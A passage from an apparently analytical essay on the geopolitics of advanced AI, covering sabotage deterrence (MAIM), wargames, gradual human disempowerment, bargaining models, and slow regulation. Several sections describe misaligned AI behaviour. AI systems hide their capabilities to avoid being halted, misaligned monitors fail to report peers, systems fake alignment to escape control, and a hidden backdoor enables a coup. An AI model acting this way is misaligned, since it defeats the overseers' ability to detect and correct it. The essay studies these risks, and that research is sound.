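Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that won't stop, because defending data centres takes money and time away from research, and rivals could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain that this matters to the proposal because rivals could threaten projects only with missiles if those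 projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. But projects that a foreign government can easily break into may also be easy targets for other thieves, so states would have to accept a serious risk for the sake of a balance they may not trust.

The two sides also need a shared understanding of what would trigger an attack. The main threshold Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without people. Critics reply that a state could approach this threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. People were still involved in most of Google's code changes in October 2026, and nobody has said how far that share would have to fall before a rival should act. MIRI also fears that automated research could produce a decisive advantage before anyone could respond.

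According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that thresholds need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that threshold is. Delaney adds that small attacks can reveal where a threshold lies. A vague threshold probably deters a single shocking act, such as shutting down a power grid, better than it deters slow progress in ordinary research.

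The last requirement is restraint after an attack or a concession. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was too dangerous. If China did disable American projects while continuing its own, Washington would have strong reason to escalate. A halt can last only if both sides stop and each can check that the other has, so MAIM reduces the commitment problem only if it leads to an agreement.

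Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They favour talks, inspections and gradual escalation, and they argue that states would be tempted to attack one another's projects even if no one had proposed MAIM. They are probably right about that, but a doctrine that makes sabotage legitimate could also make it more common, especially in the early years, when thresholds are vague and there are no inspections.

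Delaney puts numbers on the argument, taking the United States as leader and China as the rival. The estimates are:

- 70 per cent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence
- 60 per cent that, if so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage
- 60 per cent that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war

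Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months and the United States also gives way. Delaney describes this figure as the chance of the delay alone, but by Delaney's definitions that chance is 42 per cent, the product of the first two probabilities.

Other proposals try to make attacks less tempting without relying on threats to AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals expect to gain less from attacking it. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. Resilience is the safer policy if the main danger is a rash attack,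 but it also protects a state that really is trying to dominate the others.

### The Intelligence Rising games

Since no state has yet faced this choice, researchers have asked people to act it out. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and they may keep some decisions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often using dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

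Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe what recurred in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024:

- Teams commonly stole one another's AI models and research secrets. Quite often one bloc led in AI and the other in cyber power, so a late theft could change the balance in a single turn.
- In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.
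- Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so no single winner emerged.
- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one party usually broke it.
- No team chose to delay deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

Afterwards, the facilitators were more worried about war. They concluded that a good outcome often required an agreement guaranteeing that both democratic and non-democratic governments would keep their autonomy, whoever developed the technology first. Fearon's and Powell's theories suggest that a rising state would struggle to make this promise, and the players seem to have had the same difficulty.

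The games are weak evidence of how often any of this would really happen. The three facilitators helped design the games, ran them, and interpreted them from memory and notes, and they had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43. The rules also contributed to some of the patterns. For instance, after teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it wanted to break it, which may have given some players the idea.

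Twenty-one games took place in Britain and seven in the United States, but none in China. Players tended to portray China as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about safety. That shows how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that players can act a role confidently without portraying it accurately. The games are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail.

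### Five ways events could unfold

Most accounts of this rivalry combine a few basic outcomes.

| Outcome | How it could happen | What would make it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| One state pulls ahead | It develops superintelligence in secret, or calms its rivals with small concessions while extending its lead | Good secrecy, and rivals who underestimate the technology |
| A balance holds | Rivals stay close, or each can disable the other's projects | Theft and imitation, vulnerable data centres, nuclear forces that survive |
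| A rival attacks first | A state that expects to fall behind strikes while it still can | A fast shift in power and no credible promise |
| The rivals settle | They agree to inspections, or make a leader share its project | Early discovery and a reliable way to check |
| A group seizes power inside the leading state | People who control its AI turn it on their own government | Few people in control, or a hidden loyalty in the system |

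One outcome can lead to another. A failed attack might frighten both sides into a settlement, and a state that has pulled ahead might then suffer a coup. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay, warns that the leading state could gain time by making small concessions. It notes that after a defector exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, two years passed before foreign governments carried out inspections. In a race for superintelligence, the leading state might need a delay of only a few months.

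*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how a "snap coup" could follow a national victory. For example, an engineer could hide a backdoor in the system, and whoever controlled the AI could then ignore courts, elections and the army. This possibility also makes a settlement harder, because a rival has to trust both the government that promises restraint and anyone who might later seize that government's AI.

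*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* assumes that the leading project will try either to dominate or to share power. It estimates the probability that each attempt would avoid an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

| | Chance that the leading project attempts it | Chance that the attempt avoids catastrophe | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
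| One state dominates | 2 in 3 | 1 in 4 | about 17% |
| Several powers remain | 1 in 3 | 3 in 4 | 25% |

The essay gives the remaining 58 per cent probability to catastrophe, and six sevenths of that comes from attempts to dominate. According to the essay, these attempts are likely to be more dangerous because they encourage secrecy, haste and misuse of power. It also gives about a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031 and assumes that a stable outcome will follow soon afterwards.

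These are one writer's guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If an attempt to dominate had an even chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would fall from 58 to 42 per cent, and dominance by one state would become more likely than a world of several powers. A commenter objected that the essay's opening seemed to assume that a state could gain a decisive advantage before AI escaped control. The author replied that AI takeover was the most likely outcome and agreed that the opening should have made this clearer.

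This scheme does not assign separate probabilities to preventive attacks or internal coups. A group that seized the leading project would presumably count as one state dominating. The essay treats a global nuclear war as a delay of decades or centuries, after which the survivors would probably face much the same choice again.

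## Economies and governments that no longer need people

Competition could take away people's influence even without a war or a coup. Once machines did the work and brought in the revenue, a government or company could neglect people without weakening itself, and it might even gain on rivals that still looked after them.

### The production web

Critch illustrates this with a story he calls the production web. It begins with an ordinary software product that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions.

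1. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly, and even settle conflicts between them. Companies that keep people in charge begin to fall behind.
2. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they can agree deals faster. Together they can make almost anything without outside help.
3. One of them develops software that does engineering and improves the management software. Within a few years the companies replace nearly all their workers, who get generous retirement packages.
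4. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down.
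6. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Other versions of the story end the same way. In a second, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, some banks automate and keep the companies as customers, while governments demand detailed reports on how the companies benefit society. But some countries attract the companies with looser rules and boom, and the stricter countries then relax their rules or decline.

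Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it continues when somebody disturbs it and doesn't depend on who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Almost anyone can lead, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than keeping one member away. Similarly, a company that refused to automate would lose business to one that did. Making a single company or AI system safe would therefore not be enough, so Critch would also reduce the pressure to compete.

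The three versions show that the order of events could vary. One author wrote them all to end in the same place, so they are not evidence that the ending is likely. The weakest step is probably that every important government fails to control the companies while it still can.

### Whether aligned companies would still serve their owners

Christiano objected that a company with aligned AI could do almost everything in the story without harming its shareholders. It would automate its management, trade with other automated companies and reinvest most of its profits. But it would do this to make its shareholders richer, and they could spend the money as they liked. If oxygen ran short, the company's AI would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity for the factories. Christiano concluded that the story requires either misaligned AI or a conflict, such as a war between groups that save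 at different rates.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition can reduce it. He imagined a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that it will then serve the board less well, and the board accepts this. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never manage to agree, partly because of competition law. The AI obeys its owners throughout, and the owners give up some of what they want because their rivals are doing the same.

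Small losses of this kind could add up. If each of 10,000 successive changes preserved 99.99 per cent of what the owners wanted, only about 37 per cent would remain. This assumes that nobody corrects the losses, though a board that noticed its water supply failing would have strong reason to do so.

Both men thought that supporting humanity would take very few resources in the long run. They disagreed about the early years. Critch expected companies that cared only about power to gain a large advantage before the others could reach an agreement. He could be right, because waiting for human approval puts a company at a greater disadvantage as machines get faster.

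Christiano's argument protects shareholders, but many people own no shares. They would need some other reason for companies and governments to look after them.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

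In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A café tries to sell coffee that people like because its customers have money to spend, and most of them have money because they work. If AI did the work, wages would stop supplying that money. Companies and workers might also stop investing in human skills that they expected AI to replace, which would make people less useful even before that AI arrived.

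States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made governments more responsive. The need gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators have depended on officials and soldiers who could refuse to obey.

Culture has depended on people too, because beliefs and customs could spread only through them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems could preserve and spread such an ideology even if it had no human followers left.

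Kulveit and colleagues call people's loss of influence over economies and governments "gradual disempowerment", and argue that losses in one area could cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion, and the new laws could help them replace more people.

Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy world, which could happen if AI outbid them for land and energy. For example, a pension that doubled would buy less food and housing than before if their prices rose fivefold, however cheap entertainment and medical advice became.

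Oil states offer a partial precedent. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that states living on taxes from AI would lose their reason to look after citizens, and cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where oil revenue has had this effect. It says most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. Those citizens have little say in how they are governed, so the comparison is better evidence that people could lose political influence than that they would starve.

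Even the evidence on political influence is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that oil wealth did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

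Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the wider danger the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" of countries rich in oil or minerals. They expect capital, natural resources and control over AI to become far more important than people, which would give powerful actors a reason to break the social contract. They do not think this is inevitable.

Pensions show that a government can support people whose labour it doesn't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. However, an automated state might not need the people pensioners can now rely on, such as the judges, officials and police officers who uphold the law and the younger workers who expect pensions of their own.

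### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that the loss of wages would disempower everybody, because somebody would still own the factories and computers. If AI systems received no wages, all income would go to human owners, who could have AI invest it for them as skilfully as any competitor. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running a computer, and governments could tax whatever was left. He expects wealth to become very concentrated but to remain owned by humans.

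He makes a similar argument about politics. He accepts that states would have less reason to serve ordinary citizens, but he finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the main AI companies, would lose power if their AI were aligned. They would number only a few dozen, and truthful AI could warn them of the danger and help them reach an agreement. Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which every human loses power even though technical alignment has been solved, but he guesses that these are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

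A person who holds an office or owns a company does not always control it, though. British tax officials still work in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide what they collect or how Parliament spends it. Automated ministries might similarly keep a human at the top who approved whatever the system proposed. The monarchy's history also suggests that the transfer of power might not be quiet. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II lost his throne, before later kings gave up power more peacefully.

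Ownership is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on the state to enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn, but a person who lives entirely on dividends could lose everything if the law changed.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also contains the best version of the argument Davidson could construct, which he found more convincing than he expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and those that let slightly misaligned AI pursue its own aims gain an advantage. People who profit from this come to believe it is good, or at least harmless. They prefer AI that flatters them, and they dismiss anyone who warns that humanity's share of resources is shrinking. More careful people launch fewer AI companies and gradually lose influence. The AI never tries to seize power but is still misaligned, so the scenario fits Davidson's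 view that disempowering everyone would probably require some misalignment.

Ryan Greenblatt, in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, doubts that the loss of human labour's value would cause huge numbers of deaths, for instance from starvation. Relative disempowerment would still be a serious loss, but policies designed to prevent famine might do little about it.

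In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real ones contain unions, parties and movements that notice changes and fight over them. He does not show that resistance would succeed, but he is right that a forecast without any is incomplete. Much would depend on when people resisted, because a general strike would be a far weaker threat once the economy no longer ran on human labour.

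### Bargaining with AI that needs people less and less

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out how much AI must need people for them to stay as well off as they were before AI. He treats humanity and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, and uses these terms:

- Mutualism is a relationship that leaves both parties better off than they would be without each other. For people, the comparison is with life before AI.
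- The share people need is the fraction of resources that would leave them exactly as well off as before AI. It falls as AI helps people get more from each resource.
- Independence is the fraction of its full output that AI could produce without people. Dependence is the remainder.
- The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. It may be worse for people than life before AI, because AI could fight them or outbid them for land and energy.
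- Alignment is the weight that AI gives to people's welfare compared with its own goal.

Suppose people need a third of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and an AI with no concern for them would lose half of its output without their cooperation. The AI would give up as much as half of the resources to keep them working, so any deal that gives people between a third and a half benefits both parties. If the AI would lose only a fifth of its output, it would give up at most a fifth of the resources, and any deal it accepted would leave people worse off than before AI.

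Exchange can therefore protect people only while the AI's dependence on them exceeds the share of resources they need. Making the AI more capable doesn't directly change this condition. If the AI produced a thousand times as much from each resource, both its gain from people's cooperation and its loss from handing over the same share would be a thousand times as large.

If technology cut the share people need to 1 per cent, and that share also covered the cost of keeping them working, exchange could protect them until the AI was 99 per cent independent. Exchange could not protect them once the AI was fully independent.

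People might not get a good deal even when one is possible. An AI that can wait longer or act faster than people can may offer them just enough to keep them working. In one of Mohseni's examples, people need a third of the resources, and a good deal is possible until the AI is two thirds independent. But people fall below their old standard of living when the AI is only about one third independent, because its bargaining power grows with its independence.

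### Why competition among AIs does not rescue people

Rival AI systems might bid against one another for human help and drive up its price. Mohseni finds that this raises people's share only up to the value they add. If an AI produces 100 units with people and 95 without them, it will pay at most 5 units for their help, however many rivals it has, which is too little for people who need 10.

The economic principle of comparative advantage implies that people could still do some useful work even if AI were better at every task, because AI's time would be limited. But that work might not earn enough to pay for the land, food and energy they need.

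People also have leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails, for example by cutting off its electricity. In Mohseni's model, the AI's dependence on people and the damage they can do must together exceed the share they need. Suppose people need 10 per cent, add 5 per cent to the AI's output, and could destroy 10 per cent of it. Their combined leverage is 15 per cent, which is enough. If the AI's output grew tenfold and people still added 5 per cent, but the amount they could destroy stayed the same, that amount would be only 1 per cent of output. Their leverage would then be 6 per cent, less than the 10 per cent they need.

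Once both kinds of leverage are gone, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. If the AI's demand for resources grows without limit as it becomes more capable, its alignment must get ever closer to perfect to keep them that well off. Much weaker alignment is enough if the AI has a goal that can be satisfied.

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, and Mohseni cites them as an example of partners that were no longer needed. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, but Mohseni argues that laws help only if whoever enforces them still has the power and the wish to do so, and an AI enforcer would also have to be aligned.

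AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything of theirs. The pessimistic conclusion therefore requires that AI wants more resources, as well as that it doesn't need human labour. An AI with an open-ended goal could plausibly want more, but Mohseni assumes this without proving it. If AI remains a tool, people bargain with whoever controls it, and competition with rival states or companies could make that party want just as much.

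### Keeping misaligned systems rare

In another part of the model, the AI side is no longer a single party but many competing systems, and those that keep more resources multiply faster. Aligned systems leave some of their resources to people, while misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch some of the misaligned systems and confiscate part of their resources as a penalty. Misaligned systems spread if their expected loss, the chance of detection times the penalty, is smaller than the share that aligned systems give up.

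Suppose aligned systems leave people 10 per cent, monitors detect half of the misaligned systems, and the penalty is 40 per cent. A misaligned system then loses 20 per cent on average and keeps 80 per cent, while an aligned one keeps 90 per cent. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population and misaligned monitors report nothing, detection gets worse as misaligned systems become more common.

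| Misaligned share of AI systems | Chance of detection | Misaligned system keeps | Aligned system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 85% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 12.5% | 95% | 90% |

Misaligned systems die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half. If monitors caught only 20 per cent of them even at the beginning, the expected loss would be 8 per cent, and misaligned systems would spread from the start. If independent monitors always caught half of them, misaligned systems would die out however common they were.

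The more aligned systems leave for people, the stricter enforcement against misaligned ones has to be. If aligned systems left people 30 per cent instead of 10, and monitors caught half of the misaligned ones, the penalty would have to exceed 60 per cent. Mohseni counts any loss as a penalty, including losing customers, or losing every copy when a developer retires a model. By that definition, today's developers can impose very large penalties, so the main uncertainty is whether they can detect misalignment.

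If a rule required people to halt every AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-aligned AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to hide its abilities. Evaluators could then learn little about its capability or alignment.

### When selection rewards helping people

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find that competition could favour AI that helps people. They model families of AI systems that share software and equipment, so a single failure can disable a whole family. Systems that help people grow somewhat more slowly in ordinary times. But after a failure, people can choose which systems to restore, and if they favour those that helped them, helping people improves a system's chances of recovery.

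Suppose a failure happens in 2 per cent of development cycles, and a system that helps people gives up 10 per cent of its growth in an ordinary cycle. A family of systems that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, then disappears because nobody restores it. A family that always helps survives failures but grows slowly in ordinary cycles. The most successful family helps people a fifth of the time, so it gives up 2 per cent of its growth in ordinary cycles, and people restore a fifth of its systems after a failure.

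The table, calculated from Lo and Zhao's formula, shows the amount of help that selection favours as conditions change. Accuracy is the chance that people restore a helpful system, and also the chance that they refuse an unhelpful one.

| People's accuracy | AI's ability to restore itself, compared with people's | How often the most successful family helps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
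| 85% | None | Never |
| 100% | One tenth | 10% |
| 100% | One quarter | Never |

This protection can disappear before AI becomes fully independent. In the example, it ends once AI's ability to restore itself reaches about a fifth of people's, even if people always choose the right systems. A family could reach that point by spending on its own backups. If backups protected it more than helping people did for the same money, selection would favour buying backups and not helping people at all.

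The protection can also end even if AI's backups don't improve. If the number of AI systems grew but people could restore only a fixed number, each system would have less to gain from helping. People might also stop checking which systems deserve to be restored, since checking takes effort and everybody may enjoy the benefits of helpful AI. If those who checked gained nothing extra, selection would favour people who left the work to others.

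Lo and Zhao share Mohseni's view that people lose protection as AI becomes independent, but they also show why AI's dependence on people is not enough to protect them. If people restored every system however it had behaved, a helpful AI family would give something up to help people and gain no advantage over its rivals, because every family would share the benefits of a healthy, prosperous human population.

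In Mohseni's model, a larger penalty always makes misalignment less advantageous. Lo and Zhao's model allows for monitors who sometimes punish aligned systems by mistake, and for misaligned systems that give up some growth to look aligned or to escape control. In one example, monitors make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, and faking help reduces it by 15 per cent. Systems that really help do best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If it is smaller, selfish systems do better, and if it is larger, fakers do better because they avoid being punished by mistake. Severe penalties are therefore safe only if monitors are accurate or faking greatly reduces growth.

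Alignment produced by penalties may not last after the penalties end. If helping people reduces growth by 5 per cent in each cycle and brings no reward, a fully helpful family's size relative to a selfish one will fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 cycles. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 such cycles fit into one human generation.

Selection may also favour some help from AI, but not enough for humanity to survive. In one set of simulations, AI had to help people more than 32 per cent of the time to secure the human population's long-run growth. It helped less than that at first, but would help more as the population grew and could restore more systems after failures. In 1,000 runs that differed only in when failures happened, help rose above 32 per cent within ten human generations 52 per cent of the time. Early failures gave people time by holding back the growth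 of AI.

AI that cannot restore itself at all is less dangerous in this model. If it harms people enough to reduce their numbers, fewer people are left to restore it, so the AI population also shrinks and people can recover.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They treat helpfulness as a trait that systems inherit, and they leave out the companies that develop and deploy AI. After a real failure, a company would probably restore whichever model had earned it the most money. That would reward models for helping paying customers, but not necessarily for helping anyone else.

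### Who keeps leverage

AI could depend heavily on human labour and still pay most workers very little. If ten groups of people can supply the same thing, each has a reason to undercut the others until it gets no more than it would without a deal. Mohseni shows that this happens however much the AI needs what they supply. People have leverage only if they control something that AI cannot get elsewhere, as a small group would if it owned the factories that make advanced chips. Workers could also have leverage if they all belonged to one union and refused to undercut one another.

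Mohseni gives an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls an essential input. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI is about 92 per cent independent, even if the AI gives no weight to people's welfare. For everyone else to stay better off when the AI is half independent, it must give people's welfare a weight of at least 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the AI is 90 per cent independent, the weight must be at least 0.96.

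The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power than the small group and would lose more if bargaining failed. When Mohseni gives the majority the same position as the small group, the majority does not need a half-independent AI to care about it. Owning the input matters in this example because it improves the small group's bargaining position. A majority that could organise might improve its own position without owning anything.

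A government that tracked only average income could miss the difference between the two groups. If the 5 per cent became 100 times richer and everyone else lost half their income, the average would still rise more than fivefold.

A group that controlled chips and data centres could keep its leverage over AI while most people were left with no leverage over anything. Everyone else would depend on how that group chose to treat them, and competition with rivals would give it a reason to spend little on them.

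## Why institutions may respond too late

Governments could protect people who have lost their bargaining power, for example by taxing what machines earn or limiting what companies may automate. But they would have to act while they could still make the machines' owners obey. While AI keeps improving, someone must first notice that the technology has changed. Then enough people must agree that the change matters, lawmakers must decide what to do, and officials must make companies comply.

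### How long each stage takes

The European Union's AI Act is the first comprehensive law on AI. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 ten months earlier, but the proposal had no chapter on such general-purpose models. EU governments and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations.

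The table follows the rules for general-purpose models through the four stages, next to the American bills on the most advanced ("frontier") AI.

| Stage | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 17 months, from GPT-3 to a first draft clause on general-purpose AI (November 2021) | About 2 months, from Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) to a bipartisan House draft |
| Agreeing that it matters | 12 months, to a joint position of EU governments (December 2022) | 6 months so far |
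| Deciding | 17 months, to the final vote (May 2024) | No law yet |
| Enforcing | 26 months, until officials could fine developers (August 2026) | 18 months for most of the SAFE AI Act, if Congress passes it |

The European stages add up to just over six years. The starting points are debatable, since some officials worried about AI long before GPT-3, and some members of Congress did long before Mythos.

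Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, are taking even longer. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than five weeks before that date, the EU postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it postponed them to August 2028, more than seven years after the original proposal. The Commission had suggested a delay on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU therefore took about seven months to postpone the rules, after taking 37 months to pass them.

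One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. By then the Commission still had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Her main complaint is that the law demands too much of companies, but people who want stricter rules could make the same criticism of the delay.

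The EU can also move quickly. The law that postponed the high-risk rules banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect in December 2026, about eleven months after a scandal over such images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. The harm was easy to see, and hardly anyone defended the tools.

In the United States, Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner for an AI bill before Lori Trahan agreed. According to LawAI, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her. They published a 269-page draft in early June 2026, and the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this "fast for Congress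 on anything".

By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
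- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The act is still a discussion draft, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, co-sponsor Don Beyer said Congress must act "swiftly" and "get it right". Those aims conflict, because getting the bill right takes time and the sponsors were still asking experts for comments.

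The White House has been quicker. In October, President Trump announced a superintelligence task force, which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. Such measures take a president only weeks to arrange, and the next president can drop them as quickly.

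### How far AI moves in the meantime

*Effective training compute* measures how much computing power a developer would have needed to train an equally good model with older methods. In early 2025 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that it was growing more than tenfold a year. At that rate it would grow about 22-fold during the EU's 16-month postponement, 32-fold during the SAFE AI Act's 18 months, and more than 1,000-fold over the 37 months from the Commission's proposal to the final vote.

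Test results are a better guide to AI progress than computing power, because capability does not grow in proportion to computing power. In early 2023, the best models did little better than guessing on a set of hard science questions. Two years later, they outscored experts who had PhDs or were studying for them. The EU took those two years to finish its AI law and apply the first bans.

AI's hacking ability has changed even faster. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute had built for testing. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra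 access. Even so, AI went from beating the institute's easy network to beating its hardest in less than eight months, and the bill that Trahan had come to support because of Mythos was still not law.

A law that takes a long time to pass can still be up to date when it takes effect. A duty to report accidents or pay for damage applies to any model, however capable, while a rule that names particular tests can become outdated within months. The SAFE AI Act partly avoids this problem by letting officials set limits later, but the officials would then have to go through the same four stages on a smaller scale.

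### Decades of decisions in a few years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the mismatch would become far worse once AI could replace human researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times faster. Suppose AI now does a hundredth as much research as people, and AI research grows 25-fold a year while human research grows by 4 per cent. Total research effort would rise by about 28 per cent in the first year and more than fivefold in the second.

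"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a thought experiment in which the century after 1925 happens ten times as fast. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. If people had also thought and acted ten times as fast, events would have turned out much the same. But people would not have sped up, so for them it would have been like living through the century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

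AI could speed up some of the work behind a decision, such as drafting a law or estimating its cost. It could do much less to shorten the time legislators and voters need to understand a proposal, argue about it and change their minds. Governments could shorten the fixed schedules for elections and notice periods, but those schedules exist partly to give people time to object. Learning from mistakes can take even longer. A country that replaces teachers with AI tutors will not know how the children turn out until they have grown up. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, the EU's six years would contain more than 60 years of change.

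MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some opportunities will close before superintelligent AI can advise governments on their hardest decisions, so waiting for that advice could mean acting too late. One example is an agreement to share power. Rivals may accept one while neither knows who will lead, but a rival that has already won has little reason to.

All this depends on AI taking over research, and Google reported in October that its own research had not significantly accelerated. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the speed-up to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science gaining more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. Software regulators could therefore be overwhelmed during a decade that is fairly ordinary for drug regulators.

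### Testing early and late action

Sytsma used the RAND model of a leader and a follower to test how much a late response can achieve. The tests start from the runs in which the leader's income eventually reached 100 times the follower's. The follower adopts a policy when the gap reaches fivefold and keeps it for the rest of the 20 years.

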